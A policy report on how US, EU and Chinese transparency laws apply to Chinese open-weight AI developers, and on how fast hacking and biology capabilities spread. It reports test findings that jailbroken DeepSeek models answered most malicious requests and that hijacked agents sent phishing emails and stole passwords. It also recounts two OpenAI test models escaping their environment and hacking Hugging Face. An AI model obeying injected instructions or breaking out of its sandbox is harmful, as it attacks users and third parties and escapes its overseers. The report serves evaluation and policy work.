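All of these laws can apply to foreign developers, but in practice the state laws reach few Chinese ones. Even a model as strong as Kimi K3 almost certainly falls below their compute threshold, and a company with no money or business in the United States can ignore a fine. The EU's lower threshold covers more Chinese models, but the European Commission would also struggle to punish a company that stays away from Europe. Most of what outsiders know about the dangers of Chinese models comes from documents the laboratories choose to publish and tests other people run on the downloaded weights.

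### Which foreign developers the laws cover

New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A Beijing laboratory that sells access to customers in New York deploys its model there, so the Act covers it. The word "operating" could extend the Act much further. If a New York bank downloaded a Chinese frontier model and ran it on its own servers, the model would be operating in New York even though its developer had never dealt with anyone in the state. A court might well refuse to hold the developer responsible on that basis alone.

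SB 53 doesn't say where a developer has to be based. In *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025), the law firm Baker Botts expects California to apply the law to companies that sell AI products in the state, as it does with its other business laws.

The EU's AI Act is the most explicit about covering foreign developers. It applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Under the Commission's guidelines, uploading the weights to a public repository counts as placing a model on the market. Before doing so, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorized representative inside it, under Article 54 of the Act. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers requests from the EU's AI Office. If the representative has reason to think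 the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Open-source developers don't need a representative unless their model is classified as posing a systemic risk.

A developer can try to stay outside the Act by forbidding use of its model in the EU. If another company builds the model into a product for European customers anyway, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. The Commission can then hold the company responsible, but the company may know very little about how the developer trained and tested the model.

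The state laws usually don't cover developers in China and other countries, wherever they are based, because their models were trained with too little compute. In October 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models were below California's threshold, although US government tests had found them much easier to misuse than comparable American models. By the earlier estimate, Kimi K3 is also below California's threshold but probably above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. If so, Moonshot needs a European representative and has the full set of duties for a systemic-risk model in the EU, but has no duties for K3 in California.

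### What a regulator could do about a breach

Suppose two Chinese companies each have more than $500 million in revenue, train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and never publish a safety framework. One sells cloud services to businesses in California and keeps bank accounts and equipment there. The other has no American customers and only posts the model's weights on a public site.

California's Attorney General could sue the cloud company in a state court, which would generally have power over the company because it has chosen to do business in California. If the company refused to pay a fine, the state could try to seize its local property, though the Attorney General might have to prove that the developer, not a separate subsidiary, owns that property. But a company that wants to keep its Californian customers would probably publish a framework long before then, since writing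 one costs far less than leaving the market.

The company that only posts weights would be much harder to punish. American courts generally require a foreign company to have aimed its business at the state before they will hear a case against it, and posting a file that anyone in the world can download may not be enough. If the Attorney General won anyway, the company's money would still be in China, and courts don't usually collect fines for other governments. New York would have the same trouble collecting its penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing ownership filing, because the company would have no assets the state could seize.

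That filing would be especially informative about a private Chinese laboratory, because outsiders often know little about who controls one. The laboratory would have to name its current owners and anyone who held at least 5% of the company in the past five years, and give the addresses of its main place of business and its New York offices. But a laboratory without a New York office has the least reason to file.

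Real companies often fall between these two. Moonshot posts its weights publicly, but it also sells access to its models, and the K3 license requires large businesses that sell access to make a separate agreement with it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reports that Moonshot seeks a share of these companies' revenue and that Alibaba has started to do the same. Such agreements could help a state show that a Chinese developer does business in America. They could also help the state collect money if it wins in court, because a court can sometimes order companies that owe the developer money to pay the state instead. A developer could avoid this by giving its weights away with no conditions.

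Chinese laboratories also have a commercial reason to publish their models' weights, the kind of release that is hardest to regulate. In an interview that appears in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), Li Zixuan, a product director at the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, said his company had to publish its weights to enter the American market at all, since "people just don't accept your API" (the connection through which customers' software uses a model that the developer runs). An American business that distrusts a Chinese online service can run the downloaded model on its own computers. The Chinese developer then needs no American servers and may not need American customers.

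The Commission has stronger powers than the states. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, and it can also order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An order to withdraw an online service could work well. An order to withdraw an open-weight model might remove the official download, but it wouldn't affect copies people already have. The representative is useful mainly as the Commission's contact in the EU, and a company that intends to ignore the Act can choose not to appoint one.

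These difficulties depend more on business ties than on nationality. The EU can enforce its rules against American developers because they have European customers and subsidiaries. States could enforce their laws against a French or Canadian company with many American customers for much the same reason. If a French or Canadian developer only gave away weights, California could find it nearly as hard to fine as a Chinese one, although officials in France or Canada would be more likely to help.

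### What China requires of its own developers

China's main rules for chatbots are stricter than a transparency mandate, but the public learns less from them. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China must pass a security assessment and register with the government if the service could influence public opinion. In practice, this applies to most popular chatbots. Webster calls China's rules for services hosted in the country unusually well developed, especially on political censorship and monitoring. The rules cover development from the choice of training data to the finished online product.

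The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, publishes lists of the services it has registered but not the assessments. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone tested a registered chatbot's ability to help with a weapon. The 2023 measures also exempt companies that don't offer their service to the public in China, so a laboratory that only published weights for foreign developers would not have to go through this process.

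Since then the regulator has avoided new binding laws and worked mostly through a standards committee, TC260, which updates an AI safety framework every year, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Version 2.0, released in 2025, warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) welcomed the warning but found the remedy unsatisfying because the framework only called for stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from such models. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

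China also added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the article commits the government to supporting AI research and improving risk monitoring and safety evaluation. These commitments apply to the state, so a developer that discloses nothing does not violate them.

In 2026 Chinese officials and scholars began to debate whether laboratories should be allowed to publish their strongest models. At a meeting convened by a court in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three levels of control, according to Cheung and Wang. Developers would only have to file paperwork for basic open-source technology. More advanced technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers generally couldn't publish technology that directly affects national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants the government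 to ban the release of any weights that people could use to work out how to make components of chemical or biological weapons, or to find flaws in computer systems.

In July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss similar restrictions, which would limit foreign access to their most advanced models. The strictest option was to bar public release, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026). But Webster argues that the government has not yet decided how to balance the benefits of open release against the risks. China's leaders could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, but evidently found the risk acceptable.

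One new requirement does apply to open-weight releases. On October 16, China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and from the same day exporters had to register certain transfers abroad, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. The proposal covers running a model that contains restricted technology on servers overseas. It excludes access through websites, apps and APIs, and technology that developers have already made public. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the proposal distinguishes between letting foreigners use a service and giving them the technology behind it. The ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports.

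This distinction is almost the reverse of the one that matters for enforcing American and European law. Foreign regulators have more influence over a Chinese company that sells a service in their markets than over one that gives its weights away. Beijing proposes to oversee the transfer of weights but not the service, so it could become the only government able to block a Chinese company's release of weights in advance.

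The public has learned very little from the registrations so far. DeepSeek's approval became known through a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026). The account named one other company, MiniMax, which is listed in Hong Kong. MiniMax also notified the stock exchange that it had completed registration for the open release and overseas licensing of several recent and forthcoming models, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). Yicai's summary of the notice doesn't name the models or mention any safety findings. Investors could learn from it that MiniMax was free to export, but it contains no information that a health agency or software maintainer could use.

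Even the published rules are hard for foreigners to follow. The China AI Bulletin notes that the sources are in Chinese, that several agencies share responsibility, and that no single reader can keep up with all the technical and policy documents. Chinese regulators may therefore know a good deal about a model without that information reaching the people who run it abroad. In September, the United States and China set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could pass on some of this information, but only between the two governments.

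### What Chinese laboratories publish voluntarily

In late 2025, leading Chinese companies published much less about catastrophic risk than their American competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of an index that compares AI companies' safety practices, listed safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

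The state laws can't have caused this difference, because SB 53 only took effect in January 2026. The American companies had already written their frameworks by then, partly under pressure from customers, governments and their own staff, and after several had made public commitments. A law requiring frameworks from Chinese companies might therefore have more effect than SB 53 has had in the United States, if anyone could enforce it.

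Chinese laboratories publish a lot of technical detail. Moonshot, for example, has revealed more about K3's design than most developers of closed models reveal about theirs. But K3's model card includes none of the standard tests of biological risk, whereas a large developer reporting under SB 53 would have to summarize its assessment of catastrophic risk.

DeepSeek's technical report on V4 also shows a weakness of voluntary reporting, which is that the developer chooses the tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference came largely from tests that DeepSeek's report left out, so the company's figures needn't have been false. CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's tests, on graduate-level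 science questions, and got the same result.

Some Chinese developers have since become more cautious. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, and in October that Moonshot had curbed its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. No American law required either company to take these steps.

People outside the laboratories, including some in China, have started to fill in some of the missing information. A large state-affiliated Chinese think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Concordia AI also runs its own tests, and in May 2026 it found that models' safeguards against misuse were improving but their safety against loss of control was not.

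### US government tests of Chinese models

CAISI can download the weights of a Chinese developer's open-weight model, test it on rented chips and publish what it finds, all without the developer's permission. The center is part of the Commerce Department, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models.

CAISI's first major study of this kind, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The most worrying results were about security. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, which words a request to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested whether malicious instructions could divert AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, from the user's task.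 Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulations, some of them sent phishing emails or stole passwords.

A business choosing a model could act on these figures immediately, for example by not letting a DeepSeek agent read email from strangers. But an SB 53 report might not have included them even if DeepSeek had been a large frontier developer, because the law focuses on catastrophic risk and lets each company choose its own tests.

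CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, was mainly about capability. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, including one that CAISI had built itself and kept private, so that DeepSeek couldn't have trained the model on the answers. CAISI chose the set before seeing the results. Six of the benchmarks show how much the comparison depends on the field:

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
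|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |

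CAISI used a method from educational testing to combine its results into one ability score per model. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI estimated θ and δ from the results, then rescaled θ so that an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. If V4 solves a task half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 about a 75% chance of solving it and GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance.

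The table shows that V4 was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics and on one of the science tests but well behind in hacking, which contradicts the method's assumption that a model better at one kind of task is better at all of them. CAISI's overall estimate that V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models depends on its choice to give the five fields equal weight. The hacking score by itself is a better guide to the risk of cyberattacks, though it is less certain than the other scores because CAISI estimated it from only some of the tasks.

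A skilled attacker with a larger budget might also get more out of V4 than CAISI did. In the agent tasks, CAISI limited how much text each model could process and used a ready-made agent from Inspect, an open-source testing framework. Using the same conditions for every model makes the comparison fairer, but CAISI acknowledges that its scores on one well-known programming benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of such conditions.

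Readers also have reason to be wary of CAISI's 2025 study because it comes from the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI and has an interest in the result. When the study was published, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it proved that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The comparison of refusals may also favor closed American models if their developers' extra filters were running during the test, since DeepSeek's downloadable weights come without such filters. The numbers are still more trustworthy than Lutnick's summary of them. In 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Others can also download the weights and repeat the public tests, though not the private ones.

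Government testers have since examined more Chinese models. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2. According to Webster, a joint US and British analysis rated recent Chinese models well below the best American ones at hacking. It also found that K3's safeguards didn't stop the model from trying to develop attacks on software, which Moonshot's own benchmark tables don't show.

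These tests can partly replace the release report that a covered developer would have to publish, and for an open-weight model they may be more reliable because the tester is independent. They can't replace the other duties, because nobody can tell from the weights what the company saw during training, how it uses stronger models internally, or whether it has had a serious incident. CAISI's evaluation of V4 also didn't report any test of whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

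Outside testing is most limited when a Chinese company doesn't release a model's weights. Cheung and Wang note that ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. A foreign tester would have to use ByteDance's own service, where the company could see the requests, change the model between tests or close the tester's account.

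## How far has dangerous capability spread beyond the covered developers?

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model in general ability. The lag is roughly four to seven months in hacking, the dangerous skill that outsiders have tested most. There is no good public figure for the lag in ability to help with biological weapons.

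The leading open-weight models almost certainly fall below the state laws' compute threshold. Artificial Analysis' comparison table, *Vergleich großer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (>150B)*, lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 104 billion active weights, the same as K3. Amazon's Ergo has 55 billion, so by the 6ND rule it would need about 300 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Amazon could still qualify as a frontier developer through another model.

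### Counting the days

Capability lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a leading model and appearing in models that others can obtain. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates it from an index that combines many tests into one score. The lag is the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as the open-weight model to the day the developer published the open-weight model's weights.

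Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4. The model scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had followed by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

The lag between open-weight models and the best closed models grows by a day every day until someone publishes a stronger open-weight model, and then it drops. An average over several months is therefore usually longer than the lag on release day. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its October 2025 estimate of about three months. Raschka's release-day figures don't show a steady narrowing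 either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130, and Kimi K3 was 95.

All of these figures are less exact than they look. Edwards and Emberson's data give Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range extends from below the score of GPT-5, which was eight months older, to above that of GPT-5.5, which came out three days later. Some of the uncertainty is probably common to all the models, so comparisons between them are more reliable than this range suggests, but a difference of a month or two between estimates may mean nothing.

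Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones by the length of the tasks they can do, measured by how long each task takes a skilled person. The length of task closed models can handle doubles about every 5.5 months, and open models are about 4.4 months behind, so closed models can do tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla promotes open software, but its result is close to Epoch's.

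### One model, several lags

The estimated gap between open and closed models depends more on the choice of tests than on the arithmetic. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers may have trained on the public questions, even by accident, or on data chosen to resemble a well-known test.

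Estimates of how far a single open model trails closed ones can differ by months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb, matches each open model with the earliest closed one that has the same score on a general index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated attacks on whole networks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers several fields and includes a private programming test, as did CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4.

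| Measure | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Lag of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| General index, yaroslavvb | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | 5 months | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack, AISI | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| Overall ability, CAISI | About 8 months | About 6 months |

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show that public benchmarks can overstate how close a model is to the frontier. On public graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. On a private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on the private test it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6.

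Easy tests also hide gaps between models. All five models in CAISI's comparison scored at least 95% on each of three mathematics tests, so those tests couldn't have shown a large difference between them. For this reason, comparisons over several years have to keep changing tests. SemiAnalysis uses a new group of tests for each period and scales the scores so that the best in each period is 100.

A determined attacker might get more out of these models than AISI's tests did, as with CAISI's tests of V4. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the models because it didn't try to tune them or their tools for the tasks.

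### Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro and hacking

When Moonshot announced K3 in July 2026, the lag seemed almost gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building web pages. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) ranked K3 third on a general index, behind those two models. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

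Hacking tests a week later, however, put Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers told the models to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The testers also gave each model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker wanted, but K3 did this for none of them.

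K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten tries, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. But the simulated network was easier than many real ones, since it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Later measurements fit a lag of four to seven months. AISI's July estimate was in that range, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put China six to twelve months behind on the most dangerous hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The measured lags are at or below the bottom of his range.

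K3.1 Pro then made up most of K3's remaining deficit. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest network. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before K3.1 Pro's weights became public. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. Even if the gap stays constant, each open-weight release still gives the public a more capable hacking model.

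K3.1 Pro reached this level even though Moonshot had tried to limit its hacking ability. The company removed hacking-related material from the training text and practice tasks, while keeping general coding skills. It said it didn't want to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version trained with that material scored 90.5%. The predecessor had scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

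The score would have risen by 57.5 percentage points from one model to the next, but removing the material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Much of a model's hacking ability seems to come from general skill at programming and long tasks, which no developer wants to remove. Someone who downloads the weights could also train the model on the missing material.

Even before K3.1 Pro, open-weight models could carry out some attacks cheaply. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) examines the days between a software maker publishing a security fix and users receiving it, when an attacker can use the fix to work out the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

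In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments could no longer restrict powerful hacking AI to well-meaning users. This was premature, because the best open-weight model at the time got only a third of the way through the simulated network attack. The argument became much more convincing in November. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as the earlier Mythos model that Anthropic restricted in April, roughly that level of ability went from being available to a few selected customers to being publicly downloadable in seven months.

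### Biological risk

The public evidence on biology is mostly about whether models refuse. When CAISI asked models a set of sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored only willingness and detail, so a detailed wrong answer would have counted as much as a correct one.

SaferAI, a nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, which concerned knowledge useful for both research and weapons.

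The lag can also be estimated indirectly. In April 2025, the month it released o3, OpenAI warned that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Edwards and Emberson's data give o3 a score of 147.3 and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, a score of 148.2. If a model's usefulness to novices for this purpose depends on its general ability, then nine months after the warning anyone could download a model about as useful to them as o3.

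That is a big assumption, because general indexes depend heavily on programming and mathematics, and a developer can leave biological material out of training. A would-be attacker also needs laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text. The lag for written biological advice is probably less than a year, but these tests can't show how much the advice would help a novice in a laboratory.

### Why capability spreads while the leaders stay ahead

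*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how a capability can spread without its pioneers losing their lead. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, it costs less to train a model to a given level, so more developers can afford it (the "access effect"). The same improvements let each developer get more from its budget (the "performance effect"), so the developers with the biggest budgets still tend to reach new capabilities first.

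Suppose that training a model with some dangerous skill costs $100 million today, and that training efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year. In two years, training the same model will cost $16 million, which many more companies can afford. A company that still spends $100 million will then be able to train a model that would cost $625 million with today's methods, and that model may have skills that nobody has tested for yet.

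The same reasoning gives a rough prediction of the lag. If the leaders' training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI has found, and efficiency grows 2.5-fold, together they grow 12.5-fold a year. A developer that always has a fiftieth of the leaders' compute, which may be more than Moonshot had for K3, would match today's leaders after log 50 / log 12.5 ≈ 1.5 years. The measured lags are much shorter.

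Cheaper training can't fully explain the discrepancy. Followers also benefit from published research and from knowing which approaches worked. Some may use distillation. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. A company that relied on distillation could stay close behind the leaders on a small budget, but would have trouble passing them. Some of the discrepancy may also come from benchmarks that overstate the followers' capabilities.

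Running models is also getting cheaper, which lets more people use a capability once it exists. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 now would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell even faster, dropping 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

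In AISI's network attacks, a full-length attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro didn't get as far as the others, but someone could run it 70 times for the cost of one attempt with Opus.

### What is still concentrated

Lags like Raschka's are measured from the day a closed model goes on sale, but he notes that laboratories may have had equally good models for some time before that. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, the true lag is three months longer than the published one. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected users. It scored 57% on the Chrome test, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, the best generally available model in the comparison, and 21% for GLM-5.2.

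China's developers also have much less computing capacity. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of the country's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world. A company with this kind of shortage can still carry out a strong training run, as K3 shows, but it can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. Both limits would matter more if AI systems came to do most AI research.

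Few organizations can make a leading open-weight model, though anyone can copy one. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较* puts models from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and the American start-up Thinking Machines at the top of its open-weight ranking. Not all of these companies count as large under the state laws. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continues, Z.ai will pass $500 million in 2028, so it wouldn't count as large until January 2029, even if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations before then.

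The strongest open models need expensive hardware. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips, before the model has processed any text. In practice a user would want two servers with eight chips each, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy. But renting 16 chips costs only $32 an hour at the rate of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. The expense therefore mainly stops people from running the model privately, where no cloud company could notice what they were doing.

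This obstacle is shrinking too. Tencent's Hy4 has about a quarter as many weights as K3.1 Pro, but it scores 326 on the index that Raschka uses, only 11 points lower. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the leading models from a year earlier or less.

Closed developers may gain a more lasting advantage from their customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests they could train models directly on user feedback, which the developer of a downloaded model mostly doesn't get.

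### Which capabilities have spread

The measurements support a rough classification of capabilities as of early December 2026. A capability is "already general" if anyone can download a model that has it and rent the hardware to run that model.

| Capability | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answering graduate-level science questions | Already general | Several open models score within a few points of the best |
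| Turning published browser fixes into attacks | Already general | GLM-5.3 did it for about $1,000 each |
| Breaking into a small, weakly defended network | Already general, but unreliable in K3 | K3 succeeded once in ten tries |
| Long attacks on better-secured networks | Reached others within months | K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 after about five months |
| Reliably taking over Chrome through a known flaw | Covered developers only in July, uncertain now | K3 failed all 41 tasks, but K3.1 Pro is a much better hacker |
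| Whatever Fable 5.2 and unreleased models can do beyond K3.1 Pro | Covered developers only | No open model has matched Fable 5.2's overall score |
| Practical help with making a biological weapon | Unknown | Tests cover refusals and written answers |

Capabilities can move down this list of restrictions quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. If the measured lags of three to seven months hold, open-weight models will match it between February and June 2027, probably in general ability first and in hacking later. If Epoch's finding about home computers also holds, a model that runs on one will match Fable 5.2 by about November 2027.

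## How much of transparency's benefit survives when many actors hold the capability?

When many actors hold a dangerous capability, disclosure by the leading companies can still warn everyone else about it, but it does little to make the other holders more careful. How much of the benefit survives therefore depends on who is likely to cause the harm. Transparency keeps most of its value if the main danger is that a leading laboratory loses control of its own model. If the main danger is instead an attacker with a downloaded model, most of the value comes from what defenders do in the months before the attacker can get that model.

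### Four ways disclosure can help

A published report can warn people outside the company about a new capability, so that a software maintainer or a health agency can prepare. It can also pressure the company to behave better, since customers, employees and prosecutors can compare its conduct with its promises. Incident reports can teach other developers how things go wrong. Over several years, these documents can give legislators evidence about whether to tighten the rules or drop them.

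Pressure works only on the company that discloses, so it reduces the danger only as far as that company was likely to cause it. Warning, learning and evidence can also reduce the danger from people who disclose nothing, but only if somebody reads the information and acts on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same point about risk assessment, which he thinks lowers risk "only if it led to some other countermeasure being implemented".

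That remark comes from a discussion of a future technology that could make it easy to devastate civilization. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) suggests that continued progress may eventually produce one. States can't reliably stop every small group from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve problems that need all of them to cooperate, and a few people would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, which is far more than the 50 deaths or injuries in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But his classification of disasters by who would cause them and why is also useful for smaller ones.

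### Loss of control inside a leading laboratory

If the most likely catastrophe is that a company loses control of its newest model, a few covered companies account for nearly all the risk at any given time, and the thousands of people running older models add little. All four benefits are then available. A company's staff can hold it to its framework, other leading laboratories can learn from its failures, and the state receives summaries of the risk from the company's internal use of its models.

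Bostrom's closest case is an accident with a new technology. Before the first nuclear test, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He thinks extra caution by the pivotal actor can help in such a case, unless a rush of less careful actors follows with the same technology. In AI, others follow within months, so a careful leader gains time, which is useful if someone works out how to control the leader's models before the followers have similar ones.

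Competition can weaken the pressure that transparency puts on a company, even one the law covers. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed ten more years to be sure. The project's leaders might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. A laboratory that finds a similar risk in its own model might do the same for fear of a rival. Disclosing the risk would let outsiders object, but the laboratory would still have a reason to hurry.

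Incident reporting under SB 53 has already failed for a reason other than narrow coverage of developers. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI is almost certainly a large frontier developer under the law, but California said the intrusion didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's incident categories mostly require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to reveal it. Lower compute and revenue thresholds would have brought more companies under the law without making this incident reportable.

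### Misuse by whoever is least careful

Transparency does less if the most likely catastrophe is an attack by someone using a widely available model. Bostrom's example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Hardly anyone would want to, but among billions of people a few would. He thinks one actor's decision to be more cautious would do "basically nothing", because someone else would still build the bomb.

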